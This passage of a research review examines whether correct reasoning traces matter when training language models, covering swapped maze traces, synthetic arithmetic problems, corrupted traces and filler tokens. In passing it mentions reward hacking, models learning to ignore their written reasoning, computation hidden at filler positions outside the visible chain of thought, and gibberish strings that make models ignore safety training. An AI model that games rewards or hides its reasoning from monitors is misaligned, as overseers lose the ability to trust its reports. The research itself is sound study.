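| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
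| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces led to better answers than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse answers in four. One of the three improvements, for Qwen on bAbI, was a difference of three questions out of 376. These results support the modest claim that correct traces don't reliably produce better answers than incorrect ones.

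These results are weaker evidence about why traces help, because answer-only training beat training on correct traces in five of the seven comparisons. The only large gain from traces was Qwen's on MARCO, where its answer-only score of 3.4% looks suspiciously low, since the smaller Llama model scored 33.4% with the same kind of training.

It is also unclear how wrong the incorrect traces were. On CoTemp, the two smaller models trained on wrong facts still passed the fact-finding check on 56.9% and 73.6% of questions. On MARCO, they passed it more often than the models trained on correct facts. Either these models often recovered the right fact despite their training, or the scoring counted some wrong facts as right. The bAbI results are easier to interpret because the models trained on incorrect traces never passed the check but still answered most questions correctly.

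### What the 28% figure measures

The abstract reports that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. Read literally, this is the share of all test problems for which the model produced both a correct trace and a correct answer. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of correct traces that lead to a correct answer, which can be much higher.

On bAbI, the models trained on correct traces got both the trace and the answer right for 22.6% of questions. They found the right facts for only 24.7% of questions, so at most that share of their traces can have been fully correct, which means at least 91% of the correct traces preceded a correct answer. But at least 92% of the incorrect traces did too, which supports the group's broader point that, on this dataset, whether a trace is correct barely predicts whether the answer is right.

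Bhambri and colleagues don't show which models or datasets the 28% comes from, and their other figures are too inconsistent to recover it. For example, they report correct traces before wrong answers in 94.76% of MARCO samples for the Llama model. But in their results table, that model finds the right facts only 21.4% of the time, so correct traces can't have been that common.

They also tested statistically whether correct traces and correct answers were independent, found no significant link, and concluded that the two were independent. However, failing to find a link does not show that none exists, and they tested only models trained on incorrect traces, where a link would be least likely.

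### Which traces readers preferred

Readers' ratings ranked the types of trace much as they did in the group's other paper. Each of the study's 100 readers saw five examples of one type and rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings, where higher is better in the first column and worse in the others.

| Type of trace | Helped explain the answer | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
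|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by R1 | 3.31 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Summaries of R1's traces | 4.53 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Explanations of R1's traces | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Rule-generated and correct | 4.86 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.42 |

As in that paper, training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy, except with Qwen3-8B. This suggests that a developer may want one text to train the model on and another to show users, as Bhambri and colleagues recommend. But the rule-generated traces are only two steps long and R1's are much longer, so the ratings may largely reflect length. No readers saw the deliberately incorrect traces, so the study doesn't test whether people notice errors.

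### Changing numbers, deleting steps and moving them around

Some of the clearest evidence that relevance matters came before the maze study, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (February 2025). Li, Cao and colleagues edited traces used for distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Each example had a long section of thoughts followed by a written solution.

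Training on the unedited examples raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. The table shows average accuracy after training on edited versions. Light edits changed 20% of the digits or keywords, or 33% of the steps. Medium edits changed 50% of the digits or keywords, or 67% of the steps.

| Edit | Light | Medium | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5% | 64.2% | 2.7% |
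| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 62.3% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with other problems' steps | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.8 points. The keyword results rise and then fall, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are.

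Random digits did surprisingly little damage until every digit was random. Even with 70% replaced, accuracy was 62.0%. Simple arithmetic offers one explanation. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the chance that a given position still holds the right digit is

```
0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37
```

and the chance of any particular wrong digit is 0.07. The right digit is still by far the most likely, so a model that learns these probabilities and picks the likeliest token can still calculate correctly. When all the digits are random, every digit has a chance of 0.1 and the numbers in the traces teach the model nothing.

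Shuffling or deleting steps did more harm. After training on fully shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used such keywords 45 times as often as the original model but was less accurate, so imitating the style of a long trace was not enough.

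*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that deleting redundant steps from the middle of traces can instead improve accuracy in models that are already fairly capable. Li and colleagues deleted steps whether or not they were redundant.

The test in the last row of the table is the closest to swapping traces. In its complete version, every step in the thoughts came from some other problem, while the written solution stayed correct. The model trained on this data scored 44.5%, compared with 49.5% when the thoughts were deleted and 56.7% before any training. Training with unrelated traces was therefore worse than training without traces, the opposite of the maze result.

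A swapped maze trace is a coherent log of a single search, but these traces combined steps from many problems, so some of the harm could come from their incoherence. Fine-tuning the same model on whole traces from other problems would show how much of the harm is due to incoherence.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content doesn't. But they use "structure" broadly, counting the replacement of a geometry step with one about combinatorics as a structural change even though it changes the content as well as the order. A better summary, suggested by Wang and colleagues' earlier prompting experiments, is that a model can tolerate many local mistakes if the steps are relevant and in a sensible order.

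### Wrong answers after mostly sound steps

Li and colleagues also trained the model only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. It scored 63.1%, which they describe as only 3.2 points below the score from training on correct traces. Correct traces had added 9.6 points, so the wrong ones still gave about two thirds of that gain.

Later work found even smaller losses. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, then trained other models on either the 22,222 correct attempts or the 25,778 wrong ones. On maths tests, the models trained on wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy, and 94.7% of the improvement, of those trained on correct attempts.

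They then tested some of the models on the training problems. One model solved 13.1% of them before training, 34.6% after training on wrong attempts and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Its improvement after training on wrong attempts means it can't simply have memorised the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues argue that such training mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into long, step-by-step solutions. As evidence, they found that models improved just as much when trained only on problems they could already solve.

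This explanation depends on the wrong attempts containing plenty of good reasoning, and other studies suggest that they do. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two language models to grade samples of 10,000 wrong attempts, and the graders judged most of the steps correct. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues read a much smaller sample themselves. Six of ten wrong-answer solutions by one model had only minor problems, while four of its ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed, so the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the steps.

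Some traces labelled wrong may have right answers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on maths traces with wrong answers gave much better results on other subjects than training on traces with right answers. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on general reasoning tests was 66.2% against 51.4%, with no difference in maths. But when the researchers had another model classify the errors in the 3,660 wrong maths traces, it put 2,599 of them under "evaluation system". The name suggests that the fault often lay in how the answers were marked, in which case most of the traces could have been right.

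Traces with correct answers did better, however, in a 2025 experiment by Lippmann and Yang, described in *Stepwise-Querying* (2026). Training on traces that kept the style of good reasoning but ended in wrong answers still improved on the base model, though by less. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered traces gave 50.0% on a competition maths test, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 with correct answers. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and removing wrong answers had also removed many of the long attempts at hard problems.

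### When the steps themselves are wrong

Making the steps worse on purpose has a clearer effect. Chandra and colleagues asked a large model to write solutions full of errors, including invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had correct answers. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on each mixture and tested it on competition maths.

| Share of flawed solutions | Accuracy |
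|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| All | 8% |

The model had scored 12% before training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. Unlike the swapped maze data, these solutions all end in wrong answers, and the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the wrong answers.

Chandra and colleagues found that correctness mattered more on Countdown, the number game from the *Stream of Search* experiments. Models trained on correct solutions solved 34% to 38% of problems, while those trained on wrong solutions solved 16% to 21%. A solution that misses the target must go wrong somewhere in a short series of operations, so it has fewer correct steps to learn from.

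Misra and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, for all six of their kinds of mistake. Made-up numbers lowered accuracy the least. An error in the first equation lowered it more than an error in the last, as expected if a model learns from the steps, because an early error can make every later step wrong. But further training with GRPO brought accuracy almost back to the level of models trained on clean traces, regardless of how many traces had been corrupted.

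Traces with right answers but wrong steps are closest to the swapped maze data. The few studies that filter them out report improvements. *EntroCoT* (2026) describes a method for finding and removing such traces. The method raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.71% over training on the full dataset. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar benefit from choosing examples whose steps are relevant and fit together.

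Fine-tuning can also make a model's steps worse while its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model's steps before and after distillation on 784 questions that it answered correctly both times. Among the steps that could be judged right or wrong, the share with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

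## Synthetic arithmetic problems: where swapped traces stop working, September 2026

The maze experiments left open whether unrelated traces would still be enough for problems that take more steps to solve. Puduppully and colleagues, including Palod and Kambhampati from the maze studies, tested this on arithmetic word problems they could make harder one operation at a time. Swapped traces had mostly matched or beaten correct ones in the mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues. On the arithmetic problems, they never beat having no trace, and beyond about four operations they fell increasingly far behind correct traces.

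The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues built for *Physics of Language Models* (2024) to study how small models learn school-level mathematics. They concluded that their models "truly learn some reasoning skill", partly because the models wrote correct and unusually short solutions. Puduppully and colleagues chose the same generator to test that conclusion.

### A problem about manatees

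The goal in one iGSM problem is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The problem also includes an irrelevant fact, that each estuary has 2 walruses. The generator writes one sentence per fact and puts the sentences in random order.

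The correct trace gives each quantity a letter and works through them in turn.

| Letter | Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 | 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336 | 14 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and 39 becomes 16. This keeps every number between 0 and 22 and makes the sums easy. The hard part is deciding which quantities to combine. No sentence in the problem defines the last two quantities, so the model has to infer from the categories that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

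Behind each problem is a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it:

```
w → A     A → Q     w → m     Q → m     A → z     m → z
```

A correct trace computes only the quantities that z depends on, and it computes each one after its inputs. It leaves out the walruses because z does not depend on them.

Difficulty is the number of operations in the necessary part of the graph. If quantity a has t_a inputs, counting any constant as an input, then

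```
operations = Σ max(1, t_a − 1)
```

Copying a number, adding two numbers and multiplying two numbers each count as one operation. The manatee problem has five operations. Training problems have up to 15, and Puduppully and colleagues also tested their models on problems with 20 to 23.

### What the checker accepts

Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can compare a trace with it line by line. A valid trace passes four checks.

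| Check | A trace that would fail |
|---|---|
| Every letter has an earlier definition | Using m before the line that defines it |
| Every line uses exactly the inputs in the graph | Computing organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w |
| The arithmetic is right modulo 23 | 21 × 16 = 15 |
| The trace ends with the quantity asked for | Stopping at organs per manatee |

The second check fails a trace that uses the wrong quantity, even if the result is right. A and Q both equal 21, so A + w gives the right number, but the trace fails because the number of organs in a manatee doesn't depend on the number of manatees. The checker tests which quantities a line uses, but not how it combines them. In a problem about an anteater enclosure, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed, although its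 answer was 22 instead of 20.

A random guess is right 4.3% of the time (1 in 23), but a model that always answers 0 scores about 15%. The answer is 0 in 14% to 16% of the problems because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is, and a zero early in the chain often makes later quantities zero too. A score close to 15% is therefore no evidence that a model can solve the problems.

### Swapped traces, one operation at a time

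Puduppully and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 124 million parameters from scratch. The generator produced new problems throughout training, about 51 million in all, whereas the largest maze datasets had 500,000 examples. In one swapped version, each trace came from a random other problem. In another, each trace came from a problem with the same number of operations, so that harder problems still had longer traces.

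| Operations | Answer-only | Swapped-trace | Swapped-trace, operations matched | Correct-trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15, mixed | 87.6% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 89.2% | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 36.6% | 44.3% | 100.0% |
| 12 | 40.9% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 24.7% | 19.9% | 19.2% | 98.8% |
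| 20 | 18.0% | 16.5% | 16.1% | 83.3% |
| 23 | 17.7% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 58.0% |

The swapped-trace model's 82% in the top row fits the abstract's claim that swapped traces "retain high in-distribution accuracy", but nearly half the problems in that test have four operations or fewer, and every model solves almost all of those. If each number of operations from 1 to 15 had equal weight, the swapped-trace model would average 63% and the answer-only model 71%. At 15 operations, which is still within the training range, the swapped-trace model scores only a few points higher than always answering 0 would.

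The answer-only column is the baseline for the 82%. A network of this size can solve short problems without writing anything first, and the swapped-trace model solves somewhat fewer of them than the answer-only model. The unrelated traces did not help and may have done some harm by taking up part of the training. In models trained from scratch on mazes, by contrast, unrelated traces were far better than none.

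Puduppully and colleagues call the swapped traces "pure ritual", and two printed examples show why. One question was about a shark's bones and the other about the animals in a newt enclosure. Before answering each, the model wrote almost the same three-sentence trace about canned peas and canned broth, in which every value was zero. It then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. We would expect a model that always picks the most likely next token to repeat itself in this way.

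A simpler experiment helps explain why answer-only training gets stuck. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on chains of additions and subtractions, also modulo 23 and with no trace. When the facts came in the order needed to solve the problem, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer when the facts came in random order. iGSM also puts its facts in random order, so an answer-only model has to work out the order as well as do the arithmetic.

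Accuracy also depends on the number of layers. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), accuracy on a simplified version of iGSM rose from 24.5% with one layer to 73.2% with eight. Ye and colleagues found that depth mattered even for models trained on correct traces. A 20-layer model solved 99.8% of problems with 21 operations, while a 4-layer model about twice its size solved 71.7%.

The swapped-trace model probably learned to ignore its trace and work directly from the problem. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show how this can happen in an even smaller setting. They trained three-layer transformers on problems of the form a × b − c, with the product written out first, and replaced the product with a random number in some of the training examples. When such errors were rare, the models relied on the written product,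 and changing it changed their answer. Above a certain error rate, changing it made almost no difference, because the models had switched to computing the answer from the original problem. Swapped traces are unreliable every time, so training on them should teach a model to ignore the trace even more strongly. However, Puduppully and colleagues did not edit their trained models' traces, so they did not test this directly on iGSM.

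### Scrambling the start of the trace

A swapped trace is both invalid and irrelevant to its problem, so swapping alone can't show which property hurts performance. Puduppully and colleagues separated the two using the shuffled traces described earlier. The scrambled opening makes these traces invalid but still contains the right problem's names and numbers.

| Opening sentences scrambled | Share of tokens scrambled | 1 to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
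|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 29% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 61% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Answer-only | – | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model matches the correct-trace model at every level when 10% of sentences are scrambled, even though none of its traces is valid. When 30% are scrambled, it solves three times as many 15-operation problems as the answer-only model. An invalid trace can therefore be very useful, as long as it contains material from the right problem.

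The 10% result is less dramatic than it sounds because the scrambling removes little information. Scrambling always covers whole sentences, so a short trace loses one sentence and a trace for a 15-operation problem loses at most two. The first sentence can't depend on any earlier result and usually copies a number given in the problem. In the manatee problem, scrambling it would hide the 18 ilea, which the model could still read in the question. The rest of the trace is a correct derivation, but the checker rejects the whole trace because its opening is scrambled.

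The 30% model gives better evidence, because its scrambled block can hide real calculations. One of its test problems includes the total number of supermarkets on Wall Street, which is 22 + 14 = 36, or 13 modulo 23. The model never wrote this sum in readable form. Its scrambled block included the 13, and the first readable sentence after it used the letter B for the total and gave it the right value. In another problem, the model took 5 from the block where it needed 19. Every later calculation was right, but its final answer was 19 instead of 10. In both cases the later sentences use values that appear only in the unreadable block, so the block contributed to the calculation, or at least stood in for calculation done inside the network.

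There is a limit to how much of this hidden work a model can do. In a trace of 15 sentences, scrambling 30% covers five. The answer-only model solves 98% of problems with five operations, so a network of this size can manage about that much without readable steps. Once the model has to do more before its first readable sentence, accuracy drops quickly. When the whole trace is scrambled, the model does worse than one with no trace at all, despite having every correct name and number in its training data. (The scores near zero have a more mundane cause, at least on the hardest problems, where the models trained on 75% or 100% scrambled traces mostly never stop writing and so never give an answer.)

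Errors can even help if the trace marks them. In a second paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) inserted mistakes into iGSM traces. Each mistake named a quantity that the model could not yet compute, and was followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. With mistakes inserted at about half the steps, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78% to about 94%, although the model saw fewer problems in training. These mistakes are much milder than a swap, because each one only names a quantity too early and is immediately retracted, and the calculation that follows is always correct.

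### Right answers after faulty steps

The correct-trace model also writes invalid traces, and the share of its correct answers with an invalid trace rises from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, so their accuracy figures could not show how often a correct answer came with an invalid trace. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used similar problems and a similarly strict score in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, so their accuracy figures could not show this either. They also found that including step checks in the reinforcement learning reward reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

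On hard problems, the answer depends more on whether the trace is valid than the 31.6% might suggest, as the counts for the 4,096 problems with 23 operations show.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 | 1,735 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 | 2,361 |
| Total | 2,376 | 1,720 | 4,096 |

The model gives the right answer after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. Comparing these rates with those at the easier levels shows what changes as problems get harder.

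| Operations | Traces that are invalid | Answer right after a valid trace | Answer right after an invalid trace | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 40.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 96.0% | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 57.6% | 93.7% | 31.8% | 31.6% |

After an invalid trace, the model answers correctly about a third of the time at both 20 and 23 operations. (The 40.8% at 15 operations comes from only 49 traces.) The share of right answers that follow invalid traces grows because the model writes invalid traces far more often, not because it gets better at finding answers without a valid trace.

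The correlation between valid traces and right answers weakens on harder problems, as Puduppully and colleagues say, but it remains substantial. Phi, the coefficient calculated earlier for the mazes, is 0.59 at 15 operations, 0.69 at 20 and 0.62 at 23, but these values don't show the decline clearly because the checker is lenient about how quantities are combined. That leniency accounts for all 20 of the valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations and 124 of the 132 at 20. Counting those traces as invalid raises phi to about 0.84 and 0.81. At 23 operations, phi would be at most 0.69 even if all 109 valid traces with wrong answers were counted as invalid.

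Many of the right answers that follow invalid traces are right by luck. Of the 750 such answers on problems with 23 operations, 377 follow traces that have no fault in form or arithmetic but use a wrong input somewhere. In 234 of these, the wrong input led to the same value as the right one would have. In 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In four, the model never used the wrong value again. In the other 20, the model used the wrong value in working out the answer, which was still right.

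One of those 20 concerns two national parks, Amboseli and Serengeti. The model needed the total number of animals in Amboseli, which is 6 modulo 23, but it matched each exhibit with the animals of another and got 15. The problem sets the number of zebra paddocks in Serengeti at 5 more than that total, and the number of cheetah runs at 9 times the difference between the two:

```
correct:   6 + 5 = 11     11 − 6 = 5      9 × 5 = 45 → 22
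written:  15 + 5 = 20     20 − 15 = 5     9 × 5 = 45 → 22
```

The total cancels out, so the answer is 22 whatever its value.

In all 377 cases, following the faulty trace to its last line gives the right answer, so these traces are not evidence that the model found the answer some other way. They show that in arithmetic with small numbers and many zeros, a mistake can leave the final answer unchanged, much as a wrong turn in a maze with loops can still lead to the exit. With a larger modulus and fewer zeros, a smaller share of right answers would probably have invalid traces.

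Most of the remaining invalid traces, 352 of the 750, fail because the checker can't parse them. A minor slip can cause this, as in one printed example where the model wrote a capital U but had defined only a lowercase u. None of the 750 contains an arithmetic error.

The wrong inputs are the more worrying group for someone reading the traces. Just over half of the 750 traces pass every check that does not require the dependency graph, so a reader who checked the sums and definitions but did not check each line against the problem would accept them.

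### Do short solutions show planning?

Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed a quantity the question didn't need. They took this as a sign that the models planned the solution before writing it. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. Using the states at the end of the question, the classifiers predicted which quantities the solution would need with about 95% to nearly 100% accuracy, depending on difficulty.

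Puduppully and colleagues point out that the usual training traces were as short as possible. When they instead trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, it wrote an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unnecessary quantities available per trace at 15 operations. The model trained on the shortest traces wrote almost none. Models therefore learn from the data to omit unnecessary quantities, though they still have to work out which ones are unnecessary.

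Training on the longer traces unexpectedly improved results on problems with 23 operations. Two models trained this way solved 67% and 69% of them, compared with 47% to 59% for the three models trained on short, correct traces. The long-trace models did worse on problems with 15 operations. The extra sentences may have helped at 23 operations by giving the models practice at writing traces as long as the hardest problems require.

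A second objection is that every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the graph, the one that nothing else depends on, so a model could appear to plan by always computing towards the end. To distinguish this from planning, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. If the manatee problem asked only for salivary glands, a model that planned would stop at Q, while one that always computed towards the end would continue to m and z.

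When problems that originally took 20 operations were given a different question, 3.7% of the correctly answered ones had a trace with unnecessary quantities, up from 0.4% with the original question. In a version of the test with more irrelevant facts, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Almost all of the unnecessary quantities (89% to 97%) were needed for the original question.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that "minimality fails" when the question is changed. Their figures show some tendency to work towards the original question, but more than 90% of the correctly answered problems still had no unnecessary steps. A model that always computed to the end of the graph would have added steps to most of them. Ye and colleagues had also tested changed questions, and their classifiers could still identify the necessary quantities with 93% to 96% accuracy. The standard test can't distinguish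 planning from always computing to the end of the graph, as Puduppully and colleagues argue, but the results with changed questions suggest that the model does use the question to select its steps, though imperfectly.

### How far to trust the numbers

Differences of ten points on the hardest problems could be chance. Two correct-trace models with identical training settings solved 58.0% and 47.3% of problems with 23 operations, so the 10% scrambled model's score of 60.1% is a tie with correct traces. The size of the answer-only model's lead over swapped traces is also uncertain, because the group reports only one answer-only run. There is much stronger evidence that the swapped-trace models collapse. A second run of each of the two swapped versions came within two points of the first at every level in the table of repeat runs, and swapped traces score nearly 80 points below correct traces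 at 15 operations.

A larger discrepancy affects the 31.6%. Ye and colleagues report that their model solved 76.8% of problems with 23 operations with every step correct. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe but reached only 39.7%, or 41.3% with twice as much training, and they don't explain the difference. In a model that scored 76.8%, at most 23.2% of right answers could have had invalid traces, and probably far fewer did. When Puduppully and colleagues' model reached a similar score, 77.0% on problems with 20 operations, 7.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. The share of right answers with invalid traces at a given difficulty thus depends heavily on how well the model has learned the task.

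## Why an unrelated trace might help

Unrelated traces clearly beat no trace in only one of the table's three settings, mazes solved by models trained from scratch.

| Setting | Test problems | Answer-only | Swapped-trace | Correct-trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, trained from scratch | Wilson | 10.0% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| | DFS | 0.0% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| Mazes, pretrained Qwen3-8B | Wilson | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
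| | DFS | 78.2% | 76.6% | 99.3% |
| iGSM arithmetic, trained from scratch | 1 to 15 operations | 87.6% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| | 10 operations | 58.2% | 36.6% | 100.0% |

(All the maze models in the table trained on Wilson mazes.)

An explanation of the maze result has to account for both the gap between 10.0% and 83.3% and the lack of a similar gap in the other two settings. Some of the proposed explanations address only the separate question of why swapped traces sometimes beat correct ones, as they did after training on Searchformer-style mazes.

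### Extra positions as room for computation

A transformer does a full pass of computation at every position in its input, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. A Wilson maze on a 30 by 30 grid has 451 wall cells, so its description takes about 1,350 tokens, starting with the start and goal and ending with the walls. The whole maze is available only after the last wall, where an answer-only model has to begin its plan. A trace adds up to about 4,500 positions between the last wall and the first move, and the plan can use whatever the network computes at them, even if the trace tokens are irrelevant.

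This idea is older than the maze experiments. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a large language model's traces with rows of dots and found no benefit. A year later, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to use dots on 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The task suits extra positions because a network can check many triples at once. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), those models learned to use dots only when their training also included written steps that could run in parallel. The swapped maze data had no such steps for the right maze, so the maze models would have had to find a use for the extra positions without that help.

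Some large pretrained models now benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tried similar sequences on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The table shows some of their results.

| Study | Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
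|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Recall a fact and add a number | 54% | 72% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
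| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Multi-step arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Brauer and colleagues also found good evidence that the models compute at the filler positions. They used questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and copied the network's stored state at the filler positions from one question into another with a different fact but the same number to add. In the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the filler positions need access to the question. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values formed in much the same order, layer by layer, as they did without filler, which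 looked more like one ordinary pass spread over many positions than like a written derivation.

Filler can also help in ways unrelated to the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from using any earlier text, so those positions could not compute anything about the problem. The filler still helped on multiplication problems given without worked examples.

Small models might gain the most. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested filler tokens on models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, while the larger ones gained less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, about the same as guessing among four options. Jang and colleagues suggest that this happens because such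 long runs of filler are rare in training data. A swapped-trace maze model has trained on thousands of long traces, so length alone should not harm it in the same way.

Hidden parallel computation could plausibly help with mazes. Suppose the network first finds the cells one move away from each free cell. Combining this information with itself gives every cell within two moves, and repeating the process extends the range to four, then eight. A Wilson maze of this size has 449 free cells, so no two are more than 448 moves apart, and nine rounds are enough because 2⁹ is 512. Each round requires a lot of computation but very few sequential steps. No equally general shortcut is known for arbitrary mixtures of addition and multiplication, which could be why extra positions did not help the iGSM models.

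Applying the filler findings to the maze models is an inference. Valmeekam and colleagues did not look inside their networks for a computation of this kind or train a model on filler. The maze gain of 73 points is also far larger than the largest gain in the table of filler results, which is about 30 points. Baherwani and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B a lasting benefit from filler, so training with extra positions doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them.

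### The trace as an addition to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as text that the model has learned to add to its own prompt. They call the idea speculative and express it as

```
P( Sol(LLM(T + PA), T) )  >  P( Sol(LLM(T), T) )

PA = f_θ(T, LLM)
```

Here T is the problem, PA is the added text (a "prompt augmentation"), LLM(x) is what the model writes after input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The first line means that the model is more likely to solve the problem with the added text than without it. The second means that a learned function, f, selects the text to suit the problem and the model. Neither line requires the text to make sense to a person. As evidence that it need not, the paper cites gibberish strings that get language models to ignore their safety training.

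The inequality holds for any trace that helps, whether a correct A* log, a swapped one or a row of dots, so it predicts very little and can't explain why swapped traces help with mazes but not with iGSM. It also compares one model with and without the added text, whereas the 10.0% and 83.3% come from two models trained differently. A test that matches the inequality would make the swapped-trace model write its plan immediately and measure how far its accuracy falls.

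The second line is more useful. The shuffle removes any relationship between maze and trace, so training on swapped traces doesn't teach the model to adapt its trace to the maze, and f need not depend on T. If so, any well-formed trace should work equally well, and supplying the same one for every test maze should not change accuracy. This seems to be roughly what happens in iGSM, where a model wrote almost the same lines about canned peas before two different problems.

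Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that the added text may bring a problem "closer to its training distribution". If so, the text should help most on unfamiliar problems. The maze results give this mixed support. After training on Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped-trace model kept a large lead over the correct-trace model on Drunkard's Walk mazes, but lost most of its lead on the maze types without loops.

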